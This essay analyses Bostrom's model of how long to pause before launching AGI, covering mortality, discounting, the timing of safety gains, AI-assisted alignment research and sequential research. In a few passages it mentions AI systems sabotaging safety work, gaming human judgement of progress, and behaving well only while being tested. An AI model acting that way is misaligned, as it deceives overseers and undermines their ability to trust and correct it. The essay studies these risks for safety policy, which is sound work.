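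Bostrom tests his schedule against changes in mortality. In one version, the yearly chance of dying falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the pause begins, the same level he expects after a successful launch. He runs this version with discount rates of 3% and 1.5%. In another, mortality doubles to 1 in 20. His results for scenario 1 follow.

| Initial risk | Normal mortality, 3% discounting | Very low mortality, 3% | Very low mortality, 1.5% | Doubled mortality, 3% |
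|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1.1 months | 3.6 months | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 26.4 years | 43.0 years | 5.6 years |

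Bostrom writes that low mortality makes the best pause longer, "but not dramatically so". He reasons that safety gains are front-loaded, so waiting longer soon adds little safety, and that 3% discounting keeps people impatient even when they are in little danger of dying.

The results for a 20% initial risk fit that description, since the wait stays at 1.3 years. But the wait grows almost fivefold for a 50% initial risk and nearly triples for 80%. The project that starts at 80% spends almost 12 of its 18 years in the final subphase, where the risk falls only from about 32% to 25%. His comment fits the scenarios with a long Phase 1 better. In scenario 7, for example, twenty years of safety work cut the initial risk by almost two-thirds before the pause begins. For a project that starts at 50%, the wait then grows only from about 11 months to 1.3 years.

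The discount rate limits the effect. Once mortality is very low, lowering it from 3% to 1.5% lengthens the wait from 1.3 to 5.1 years at an initial risk of 20%, and from 6.3 to 14.9 years at 50%. Bostrom acknowledges that people with a low discount rate would then accept long waits, especially where the risk remains high after the first three subphases.

Testing the front-loading part of Bostrom's explanation requires a schedule without front-loading. The test uses the steady rate of 13.4% a year again, but continues it indefinitely. It applies 3% discounting and assumes that life after launch is twice as good, but leaves out risk aversion to keep the formula simple. The fall in mortality then lengthens the waits by the amounts below.

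| Initial risk | Extra wait with front-loaded progress | Extra wait with steady progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 months | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 5.0 years | 5.7 years |
| 80% | 6.2 years | 5.7 years |

Front-loading greatly limits the effect at 20%, hardly limits it at 50%, and slightly increases it at 80%. When mortality is low, people accept less risk before they launch. If the risk is already low enough when progress slows, they can still launch soon afterwards. If it is not, even a small further reduction takes years because progress is slow. Bostrom's explanation therefore holds for projects that are fairly safe by the end of the fast period, but not for the most dangerous ones.

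Doubling mortality has a smaller effect in most rows, at least in absolute terms. It cuts the wait from 1.3 years to 6.6 months when the starting risk is 20%, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 when it is 80%. When the starting risk is 50%, the wait stays at 1.3 years, because risk falls so much more slowly after the fast period that the end of that period is still the best time to stop waiting.

### Why it can pay to speed up Phase 1

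So far Bostrom has treated the date when the system becomes deployable as fixed. In another version, he also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1, even to zero if that is best, although he expects Phase 1 to be harder to control than the pause.

If Phase 1 would normally take five years and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, as in scenario 3, Bostrom finds it best to skip Phase 1 completely, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. This holds for an initial risk of 20% or 50%. The launch would come 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed.

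The fast safety work can start only once the system exists. In the basic model, a project that starts at 50% risk, takes the full five years of Phase 1 and then pauses for 1.3 years launches at about 20% risk. If it skips Phase 1, it launches five years earlier at 26% risk. The earlier launch still gives people more expected life, about 1,002 years compared with 960, because it avoids five more years of ordinary deaths.

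When the initial risk is 80% or more in this scenario, the project should do years of slow safety work in Phase 1 rather than skip straight to the burst. In scenario 5, where Phase 1 would normally last ten years, a project that starts at 99% risk should shorten Phase 1 by about seven months and then pause for 1.3 years.

The default length of Phase 1 also does not matter once people can shorten it, because the decision-maker would remove any long wait for AGI. At 5% yearly progress, the best launch date is 1.3 years from today for a 20% or 50% initial risk, 7.2 years for 80% and 10.0 years for 95%, whether Phase 1 would have lasted 5, 10 or 20 years. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then perhaps slow down before deployment.

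That advice depends on both the burst and the cost of delay. Take a project that starts at 20%, and suppose again that the only cost is a 0.1% yearly hazard of extinction. It reaches the launch threshold of 4.7% about 25 years from today if it keeps its five-year Phase 1, and after 33 years if it skips it. Speeding up delays the safe launch because the project gets the burst either way, but skipping Phase 1 replaces five years of progress at 5% with a much longer stretch at 2%.

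The model also has no penalty for rushing. The initial risk stays the same however fast developers reach AGI, and the burst removes the same share of risk whether safety researchers have spent twenty years preparing for it or none. A small penalty would change the result. In the example with a 50% initial risk, skipping Phase 1 stops being worthwhile if the rush raises that risk to about 56%. Skipping it would also be a poor choice if researchers needed some of those five years to develop the tools and methods that make the burst possible.

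## Why gains might come early in a pause: the argument premise by premise

Spelled out, Bostrom's case for early gains has four premises:

1. Researchers learn much more from the finished system than they could from its predecessors.
2. The finished system can do safety research itself.
3. Researchers solve the easiest problems first.
4. What they learn and fix on this system still holds for the system that people end up using.

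He states the first three. He leaves the last one unstated, but a model with one system and one launch date depends on it.

### Learning from the real system

Bostrom argues that until AGI exists, nobody knows exactly which algorithms and architecture it will use. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop methods that look likely to carry over, but they cannot test those methods on AGI itself. Once they have AGI, they can raise its capabilities slowly and watch what goes wrong. They can also build oversight into its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

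Better access explains only why the work would speed up, while a backlog of untested ideas could also explain why it would soon slow down again. Suppose researchers arrive with fifty methods developed on weaker systems and need two months to find out which work on the new one. Those two months would be unusually productive, but once the backlog had been tested, progress would depend on how fast people or AI systems could invent new methods. If the early gains come from a backlog, however, their size depends on how much work researchers did beforehand, whereas Bostrom's burst is the same size however long Phase 1 lasts.

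Some history supports the idea that access to capable models matters. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, had already been through something like a pause. Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the field had no general-purpose system to experiment on. Researchers worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy problems, and in her view little of this helped with later systems. She thinks they made great progress once they had capable language models, for example by training models on people's ratings of their answers.

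This is fairly weak evidence for a burst. The field was also much smaller before 2020, so capable models may explain only part of the progress since then, and not everyone shares her low opinion of the early theory. More importantly, she compares having a capable model with having none, whereas researchers at the start of a pause phase would already have studied the previous two generations of models.

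Belrose herself expects each AI system to be only modestly more capable than the last. In that case, developers would find many of the final system's faults in its predecessors and fix them before the pause began. Those fixes would still reduce launch risk, but it would already be lower on the first day of the pause instead of falling quickly afterwards.

This sometimes changes the best length of a pause. Bostrom's opening burst removes about 30% of the risk in 3.6 months. Suppose work on earlier systems had already achieved two-thirds of that reduction. Under the basic stopping rule, a project that would have started at 5% risk and paused for 3.6 months now starts at about 4% and should launch at once. A project that would have started at 20% risk should still pause for 1.3 years, because the year of fairly fast work after the burst is worth waiting for.

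Some of the jump would probably remain even if AI systems improved gradually. Some dangerous behaviours may appear only in a system capable enough to carry them out, such as one that can tell when people are testing it and behave well until they stop. Developers in a race may also move on from each generation before learning all they could from it, so a pause would start with several generations not yet fully studied. But in that case researchers benefit mainly from having time, and an earlier pause could have given them much of that benefit.

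### Putting the system to work on its own safety

In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, so it is very important to get AI systems to do alignment research safely. A developer who had just finished a very capable system could in principle put thousands of copies to work in the first week of a pause, increasing research effort far more than any hiring drive could.

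However, the researchers would be asking for help from the system whose safety they doubt. It could sabotage the work if it had bad aims, or make unnoticed mistakes even if its aims were good. Carlsmith accepts that any AI labour used for this must be suitably safe. He also points out that researchers could use it only if the pause allowed them enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable systems. A strict pause that cut off both would lose many of the expected early gains.

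Until people trust the system, they have to check what it produces, and checking may limit how fast the research goes. Benjamin Jones (2025) models bottlenecks more generally in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (He is not the Jones who wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*.) In his model, AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

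A bottleneck can limit how much AI speeds up safety research. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and they spend 20 of those days checking results. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes about 21. The checking still takes 20 days however fast the AI is, so the project can't be sped up more than fivefold.

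A fivefold speed-up in research would still be very useful, and it could last for the whole pause if the same people kept checking at the same rate. AI labour would then speed up progress without concentrating the gains at the start.

Experience with current AI agents gives a better reason to expect a burst. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a way to compare agents with people by how much each achieves as spending rises. It calls the budget at which both achieve the same amount the "expenditure horizon". The measure makes sense only if extra spending on agents loses value faster than extra spending on people. METR thinks this describes current agents well, since they do better than people on low budgets and worse on high ones.

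*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot picks every apple up to a certain height, perhaps including some that people had overlooked. It cannot reach the rest, so sending it round again adds little. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* takes up the comparison and argues that AI helps least with research taste, the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing.

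If safety research works like the orchard, a pause would start with a very sharp burst of progress. The new system would quickly solve every problem it could, then contribute little more. METR adds that an agent's horizon will probably be shorter on problems that other agents have already worked on. So if the previous generation of AI had already done a lot of safety research, the new system would add only solutions to problems that had been slightly too hard for its predecessors. Gradual improvement would therefore shrink the early gains from AI labour as well as those from studying the new system.

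The comparison has limits, though. METR's measure concerns agents that work alone on optimisation problems, such as making an algorithm run faster, and it suits problems where returns to effort are fairly smooth. Returns to safety research may be much less even. METR also expects people and AI together to do significantly better than AI alone in some cases. Finally, if developers improve the AI system during the pause, or come to trust it with harder tasks, it can work on more of the problems and the gains can continue.

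### Does early human work still matter?

If AI systems will soon do most safety research, today's human work could be almost irrelevant. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two views of this. On the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and people do some of it while AI does the rest. On the multiplicative view, people direct and judge the AI's research, so the amount of useful work depends on how well those people understand the subject.

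Suppose a problem needs 600 units of research and the AI can do 300 a year. If people have already done 10 units, on the additive view they have brought the solution forward by 12 days. Now suppose doing those 10 units taught them enough to get 25% more useful work out of the AI. The AI's share then takes about 1.6 years instead of two, which saves nearly five months.

One participant replying to the post accepts that oversight will be the bottleneck but disagrees about how to prepare for it. They recommend working on general methods of oversight, so that people can use more powerful systems without a greater chance of catastrophe, rather than studying a particular problem now in order to supervise AI work on it later. They predict that a lack of expert supervisors will not hold research back for long, but that a lack of safe ways to use the best systems will. Another participant objects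 that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to hold it constant, and that learning to measure it would take basic research.

The purely additive view seems hard to defend for the start of a pause, when people know and trust the system least. If their understanding multiplies what the AI achieves, the AI should help more as they get to know it, and they might use it least effectively in the first month.

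### Running out of easy problems

Bostrom expects progress to slow because researchers try the most promising interventions first. This assumes they can tell which ones are promising. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an argument that does not need this assumption.

He considers one-off problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Each problem has some fixed difficulty D. Once people have spent D units of effort they have solved it completely, and before that they have achieved nothing. Someone with very little idea of D might think it as likely to lie between 10 and 100 units as between 100 and 1,000. If D is somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time people have spent z units is

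P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Every doubling of total effort therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success. If x is 10 and y is 10,000, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. The first doubling, from 10 to 20, takes 10 units of effort, while the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 takes 1,000.

People who have already spent z units without success know that D is greater than z. The chance that one more unit solves the problem is then about

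1 / (z · (ln y − ln z)).

With y at 10,000, this is about 1.4% after 10 units and 0.6% after 30.

Suppose researchers have spent 10 units on a safety problem without solving it, and have been adding 2 units a year. A pause begins, and AI labour raises this to 20 units a year. The table shows the chance, as judged at the start of the pause, that they solve the problem in each year.

| Year of the pause | Without the surge (2 units a year) | With the surge (20 units a year) |
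|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 2.4% |

Ten times the effort makes success about six times as likely in the first year. In each of the first five years, the larger effort adds more to the chance of success than the 2.6% that the old level of effort would have added in year 1, so by this measure the surge more than offsets diminishing returns. In the sixth year, 20 units of work add slightly less than 2 units would have added at the start.

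The surge also makes returns diminish sooner. At 2 units a year, researchers take five years to double their total effort, but at 20 they take only six months. A bigger surge therefore brings a faster start and a sharper slowdown, unless effort keeps growing. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt notes that logarithmic returns and exponentially growing effort together give linear progress. If total effort doubled every year in this example, each year would add about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. That progress would be back-loaded by the definitions used here, because 10 points is a growing share of the remaining chance of failure.

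Cotton-Barratt also describes a version with no upper limit on difficulty. Here, if the problem is still unsolved after z units of effort, the chance that the next unit solves it is α/z, where a smaller α means that very hard problems are more likely. If researchers had already spent z₀ units when the pause began, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after a total of z units is (z₀/z)^α.

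This formula can come close to Bostrom's schedule, although he does not derive his rates this way. It does so if launch risk is proportional to the chance that the problem is unsolved, α is 0.2, and all past effort equals about three weeks of work at the pace of the pause. The formula then leaves 70% of the initial risk after 0.3 years, 54% after 1.3 years and 39% after 6.3 years. Bostrom's rates leave 70%, 52% and 40% at the same points.

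On this reading, everything researchers did before the pause is worth only about three weeks of work during it. An enormous surge of AI labour could make that true, and so could a system so unlike its predecessors that most earlier work did not apply to it. If the earlier work were worth a full year, then under the same formula the pause would remove only about 5% of the risk in the first 0.3 years and 33% in 6.3 years. Returns would still diminish, but with little early burst. So the easiest-first argument produces something like Bostrom's curve only if one of the first two premises also has a large effect.

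Cotton-Barratt's argument also describes what people should expect before they know how hard a problem is. In his model, each problem stays unsolved until it is suddenly solved, and the smooth curve comes from averaging over all the difficulties it might have. He mentions that even the average behaves differently in some cases, such as when a task includes 1,000 units of unavoidable routine work and cannot succeed until that work is done. A safety case that needed two years of continuous testing would be similar, and its gains would come late.

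Cotton-Barratt argues that across a whole field with many different problems, actual results, as well as expected ones, should grow roughly logarithmically. One of his examples is the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which has grown about linearly while spending on them has grown exponentially. He admits that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only cause.

Cotton-Barratt also says that returns may be better than logarithmic early in a field's life. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress. If returns did follow a square root, the second year of the 20-unit surge would achieve about 70% as much as the first,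 compared with 46% under logarithmic returns. AI safety is a young field, and the study of a newly built system would be younger still, so square-root returns may be the better guess.

People who expect the easy gains to run out can still favour a fairly long pause. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for alignment research, and he doubts that the gains would stay high for decades. But he estimates that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on whether it is weighed against a greater chance of some other existential catastrophe or against the deaths of people alive today. He thinks safety work could quite easily achieve this for at least several years.

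Carlsmith disagrees with Bostrom partly about mortality. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's figure of 2.5% is much too high. For a short pause, 0.75% seems better because it is the actual death rate, although that rate would rise as the population aged. If we use 0.75% in the basic stopping rule and leave Bostrom's schedule unchanged, the pause is still 1.3 years for a project that starts at 20% risk, but it grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years for one that starts at 50%.

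### Whether the safety carries over

Suppose researchers cut a system's launch risk from 20% to 10%. People get the full benefit only if they use the system in roughly the conditions the researchers tested. A launch changes those conditions, because many more copies will run, for longer, with more tools and less supervision. The developer may also soon replace the system with a larger one. If the larger system would have had a 20% risk without this work, and only half of the ten-point reduction carries over, its risk will be 15%.

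Carlsmith warns against imagining a single pause during which researchers make a lot of progress before the race resumes as before. He prefers something like a responsible scaling policy, under which a developer must meet safety standards before each new step in capability. Nobody would assume that the safety problem had been solved for good, and the developer might have to pause again at each step.

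In that arrangement, each new system has its own risk curve, and each curve may fall fastest at the start. Several short pauses could then capture more early gains than one long pause, but the remaining risks add up. If a developer launches three systems in succession, each with an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. More capable systems could also be harder to make safe, or easier if they do enough of the safety work themselves.

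A rival might also launch the next system, and safety work on the leading developer's system would do little good if the rival's system lacked it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up a little over two years after the leader paused, and a project with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. He expects this progress to slow if a pause reduced AI research overall, although AI systems that do such research could speed it up. Developers could share their safety methods, but Carlsmith notes that this sometimes means revealing sensitive information about how their systems work.

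The research that carries over best to later systems may be work on making automated alignment researchers safe, which Carlsmith singles out as an especially worthwhile goal. A particular fix may fail on the next system, but a trustworthy AI researcher could help study that system too. However, reaching this goal requires people to solve the problem of checking the AI's work, which may take longer than the first few months of a pause.

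### A fast start and a later slowdown are separate claims

Researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. Both are reasons to expect a fast start, but they do not by themselves imply a later slowdown. The case for a slowdown rests mainly on the easy problems running out and on the limits of what an AI helper can do if it does not improve. Carry-over determines how much of the progress lasts, whether it comes early or late, so it supports neither a fast start nor a slowdown.

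Someone can therefore accept one claim and reject the other, and the two have opposite effects on how long a pause should be. Evidence that researchers learn a lot in their first month with a new system would support the claim of a fast start, but it would not show how much they learn in the twelfth month.

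## Why gains might come late in a pause

The twelfth month of a pause could also be worth more than the first. If results depend on one another, or if the work needs abilities that nobody has yet, the early months may bring very little. The usual reason to expect the opposite is that researchers make the easiest gains first. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that this argument largely assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that some lines of research are many times more promising than others.

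### The exchange between Dai and MacAskill

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, discussed this with MacAskill in an online exchange about the deep, partly philosophical problems that people may have to solve for the long-run future to go nearly as well as it could. MacAskill asked whether Dai thought that "smaller pauses or slowdowns do very little". He contrasted this with his own view, so he presumably expects even a short slowdown to achieve a good deal.

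MacAskill does not think survival is enough, and has estimated that a future in which humanity survives would, on average, achieve only 5 to 10% of its potential value. But in the exchange he mostly proposes preparing for a short, busy period. He wants people to do the tedious work of training AI systems on these problems, so that the systems start making progress months earlier. He also wants the most important decision-makers to care about the problems and listen to what the AI systems find. According to another commenter, he would prefer a pause once AI reaches about human level to a pause now.

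If AI systems can do this work quickly, a few extra months could be very valuable and a few extra decades might add little. Another participant described a similar position that MacAskill might hold, in which AI systems would get through far more philosophy than people in the months that matter, and the leaders who would otherwise decide reason much less well than the best philosophers.

Dai replied that human judgement is the only way to measure progress on these problems, and that AI systems may find it easier to game that judgement than to make real progress. Leaders might therefore be unable to trust the results, or unwise to do so. He would prefer a long pause, and thinks its value could grow with its length because people may need to solve several problems together, human intelligence may improve, and society may become able to make good decisions about AI. He adds that his broader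 argument does not depend on this.

Dai's standard of success is stricter than Bostrom's. Dai counts it as a failure if everyone survives but humanity wastes most of its potential, while Bostrom's launch risk covers only deaths. Dai's list of problems that must be solved is therefore probably longer than a list for surviving the launch.

### When success requires solving several problems

Dai illustrates his point about joint success with the function

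f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10),

which gives the chance of having solved one problem after x units of time. The chance of failure starts at 50% and halves every ten units, so progress is steady. If success requires solving four such problems, and they are independent, the chance of success is f(x)⁴.

| Time | Risk with one problem | Risk with four problems | Points removed in the last ten units (four problems) | Share of remaining risk removed (four problems) |
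|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 93.8% | | |
| 10 | 25% | 68.4% | 25.4 | 27% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 41.4% | 27.0 | 39% |
| 30 | 6.3% | 22.8% | 18.6 | 45% |
| 40 | 3.1% | 11.9% | 10.8 | 48% |

Progress on the four problems together comes mostly later, even though progress on each one is steady. Early on, solving one problem helps little because at least one of the others will probably remain unsolved. Later, the joint risk is close to the sum of four small risks, so it roughly halves when each of them halves.

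The points removed also grow at first, from 25.4 to 27.0, before they shrink. To see when this happens in general, let q be each problem's own chance of failure, falling at a constant proportional rate r. With N problems, the chance of success is (1 − q)^N, and it rises at a speed of

N · r · q · (1 − q)^(N−1).

The derivative of this expression with respect to q has the same sign as 1 − Nq. Absolute gains therefore grow until q, each problem's own chance of failure, has dropped to 1/N, and shrink after that. With four problems, gains peak when q is 25%, after ten units.

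At the turning point, the chance of success is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 25% for two problems, 32% for four, and never more than about 37%. Absolute gains therefore grow only while the overall risk is above a threshold between 63% and 75%, depending on the number of problems. A project with a launch risk of 50% has already passed this stage. The proportional rate at which its risk falls will still rise, but only slightly, and will reach about nine-tenths of its final level by the time the risk is 20%. Joint success is therefore a strong reason to expect late gains if one thinks failure is very likely, but a weak one if one puts the risk at 20%.

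It also does not cancel a sharp slowdown on the individual problems. If each of the four starts at 50% and follows Bostrom's schedule, its risk falls at 70% a year, then 25%, then 5%, while the joint risk falls at about 36%, then 14%, then 3%. The joint risk falls more slowly throughout, but still clearly fastest at the start.

Dai's example also depends on the problems being independent and all necessary. The table below changes these assumptions one at a time.

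| How the four problems are related | Risk at the start | Share of remaining risk removed in successive periods of ten units |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, independent | 94% | 27%, 39%, 45% |
| All necessary, with an even chance that they stand or fall together | 72% | 35%, 42%, 46% |
| All necessary, certain to stand or fall together | 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Any three are enough, independent | 69% | 62%, 70%, 73% |
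| Any one is enough, independent | 6% | 94%, 94%, 94% |

Safety problems seem unlikely to be completely independent. A good method for checking an AI system's reasoning would help with many of them at once, and a careless developer would probably neglect all of them. If copies of one AI system do most of the research, they may make the same mistake everywhere. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that such copies have highly correlated biases. Correlation makes progress less back-loaded and, if each problem's own risk stays the same, lowers the initial risk.

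Whether every problem must be solved depends on the goal. To prevent a catastrophe, developers can use overlapping safeguards, so that monitoring catches some of what training missed. It is harder to think of a backup for solving Dai's philosophical problems, because a society with mistaken ideas about what is valuable might act on them very competently.

The problems may also differ greatly in difficulty. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a research question can account for almost all of its difficulty. The joint risk would then depend mostly on the hardest problem, and steady progress on that problem would make overall progress steady.

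When gains arrive can depend heavily on whether partial progress is useful. Cotton-Barratt describes a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, in which people divide their effort equally among the unsolved ones. They solve 58 problems with the first 1,000 units of effort and 23 more with the next 1,000. Returns clearly diminish if each solution is useful by itself, but if success requires all 100, there is no benefit until people solve the remaining 19, at around 2,500 units.

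### Research that has to happen in order

A larger workforce can't speed up research in which each step depends on the last. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks alignment involves a lot of this kind of research. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if researchers finish all 900 person-years of the divisible work in exchange.

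In this example, a pause that started with no prior progress would bring no safety until the 25th year, when it would bring all of it. Soares calls this a toy model, but he expects this kind of time to be a key resource. He doubts that a crowd could have produced general relativity without someone spending years rethinking the basic concepts. He says fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and a new generation has to learn the subject before somebody finds a better approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will probably be too few, however many people join.

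He thinks many people can share the work of observing how existing systems behave. A pause might therefore produce many early findings about these systems, but people might not develop the theory needed to make sense of them until much later.

One commenter objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, whereas engineering speeds up greatly when enough people work on it, as it does in wartime. Another replied that nobody yet knows how to solve alignment even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody had worked out a framework. If that is right, the gains from a pause would come late, because slow theoretical work would have to come before fast practical work. A third commenter thought people might never need a complete theory, because methods that work well enough on today's systems could make those systems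 safe helpers for aligning the next ones.

AI labour does not remove the problem either. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways to divide and combine their work. Replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time jump, since copies can share code and records without years of education. After that, progress could depend on how quickly people and AI systems develop better coordination tools and faster chips. Trammell is writing about technological growth in general, but safety research during a pause could follow the same pattern, with an early burst followed by a rate that might rise or fall.

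Dai suggests that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because thinkers do not have to wait for experiments. This partly answers Soares, since an AI system that thought fifty times faster than a person could do 25 years of thinking in six months, even if each step had to wait for the one before. But people would still have to check the result.

If safety problems have to be solved in a fixed order, most of the fall in risk can come late. Suppose each of Dai's four problems builds on the one before, so the whole team works on one at a time and progresses four times as fast on it. The joint risk then falls from 94% to 88%, 77%, 55% and finally 12%, with each step taking ten units of time. Working on all four problems at once also brings the risk to 12% after forty units. But if the pause ends after thirty, the risk is still 55% when the problems are worked on in order,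 compared with 23% when they are worked on together.

The need for sequential research is a good reason to expect late gains only if people are fairly sure that the sequence is long, and in practice nobody knows how long it is. This uncertainty can make the expected gains come early again. If the sequence is as likely to take between 1 and 10 years as between 10 and 100, the second year of a pause adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of finishing, and the twelfth adds only 2. Similarly, a commenter on Soares's post guessed that every doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching superintelligence is worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Going from one year to two would then be worth as much as going from five to ten.

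### Waiting for people to become more intelligent

Dai also expects a long pause to give people time to enhance human intelligence. Each group of enhanced children could speed up the research once they grew up, so progress might be slow for decades before it accelerated. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suggest that genetically engineered "supergeniuses" could help the world build superintelligence safely. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

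The main objection is that this would take a long time. One commenter on Soares's post thinks highly enhanced adults could exist in 30 years, although the most promising projects need much more money. More staff would not shorten the wait much, because children take time to grow up.

In Bostrom's basic model, just over half of the people alive today would die during a thirty-year wait. Even if enhanced researchers then made the launch perfectly safe, people alive today could expect only about 682 more years of life on average. Launching immediately would give them more if the launch risk were below 51%. The long wait compares even worse with a shorter one if risk falls quickly early on, as in his front-loaded schedule. Under that schedule, a project that starts at 99% risk and launches after 6.3 years, at 40% risk, gives people about 723 more years on average.

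These figures depend on Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5%. At the present worldwide rate of about 0.75%, a perfectly safe launch in thirty years is better than an immediate one if today's risk is above 18%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the true threshold is probably between 18% and 51%. For someone who counts only the risk of extinction from other causes, at an illustrative 0.1% a year, waiting thirty years lowers the chance of survival by just 3 percentage points.

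It also seems unlikely that anyone could hold back a finished system for that long. Bostrom puts the leading developers' advantage at a few months, and Soares himself expects a handful of years, at best, once early AGI exists. Human enhancement is therefore a better argument for a long ban before anyone builds the system than for extending a pause phase from one year to two.

If developers are allowed to improve their AI helpers during the pause, those helpers could speed up research about as much as enhanced humans would, and much sooner. Trammell mentions that AI systems may develop better judgement about research far faster than people can. Enhanced humans matter most in a pause that stops all AI development, or one in which people cannot trust the AI's work.

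### Becoming able to decide well

Dai's remaining reason is that humanity might make enough intellectual progress to reach a nearly optimal policy on AI, for example by realising that it should hold back until the risk is acceptable. The last bit of progress before that realisation would be extremely valuable because it would improve the decisions that followed.

Suppose a government has a system with a 20% launch risk. The government will launch the system when the pause ends unless it understands the danger by then, in which case it will wait until the risk is 5%. If understanding the danger takes six years, a five-year pause doesn't reduce the risk, but a six-year pause reduces it by 15 percentage points. If understanding is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, each year of pause reduces the expected risk by 1.5 points. That is 7.5% of the remaining risk in the first year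 and 23% in the tenth.

Safety research done earlier could also become more useful later in a pause. Bostrom says the value of safety tests depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. If a test reveals a serious fault in the third month but nobody in charge takes it seriously until the third year, the test does little good until then.

However, a society that agreed to a long pause and kept to it would already seem to be making fairly good decisions. The threshold matters more if the pause began for some other reason, such as two governments each fearing the other would win a race. A longer pause could also make decisions worse. Bostrom describes how people might conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Badly designed regulation could turn safety work into paperwork, and attitudes to AI could become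 too polarised for careful policy.

Good advice from AI might bring the threshold closer. Dai now thinks that people are terrible at strategy, and that strategic advice from AI would help a lot if nobody could arrange a pause. But he worries that leaders would not think to ask the right questions or would not trust the answers, and that AI systems might give different people very different advice.

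### Where checking one month at a time goes wrong

The basic stopping rule can end a pause too soon if large gains come late. This happened with the reversed version of Bostrom's schedule, in which the five slow years come first and the burst comes last. The table follows a project through that schedule from a starting risk of 25%. Under the rule, the project would launch today, because 25% is below the 31.8% threshold for slow progress.

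| Launch date | Launch risk | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 25.0% | 1,050 years |
| After 1 year | 23.8% | 1,042 years |
| After 3 years | 21.4% | 1,023 years |
| After 5 years | 19.3% | 1,001 years |
| After 6 years | 14.5% | 1,036 years |
| After 6.3 years | 10.1% | 1,081 years |

Waiting 6.3 years to launch adds about 31 years of expected life compared with launching today. But each of the first sixty months of waiting slightly reduces expected life, so a developer who decided each month whether to wait another would never reach the gains at the end.

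The monthly check is safe if the yearly reduction in risk, measured in percentage points, never grows. Under the stopping rule, waiting is worthwhile as long as p · (m₀ + r) is greater than m₀ − m₁, the gap between the death rates before and after a successful launch. The left side equals m₀ · p, which falls whenever risk falls, plus r · p, which is the yearly reduction in points. If r · p never grows, the left side can only fall, so once waiting stops being worthwhile, it will not become worthwhile again. This condition holds for steady, front-loaded and mildly back-loaded progress.

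Joint success alone therefore rarely misleads a developer who uses the monthly check. If the problems are equally hard and independent, and progress on each is steady, the yearly reduction in risk grows only while the overall risk is above about 63%. At that level the developer should keep waiting unless the risk is falling by less than about 1.3% a year. A long sequence of research, a generation of enhanced researchers or a change in how governments decide is a bigger problem, because each could bring a large gain after years of very little.

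In those cases the developer has to compare whole pauses. The table uses Bostrom's basic model to show how low the risk must be at the end of a wait for waiting to be better than launching today.

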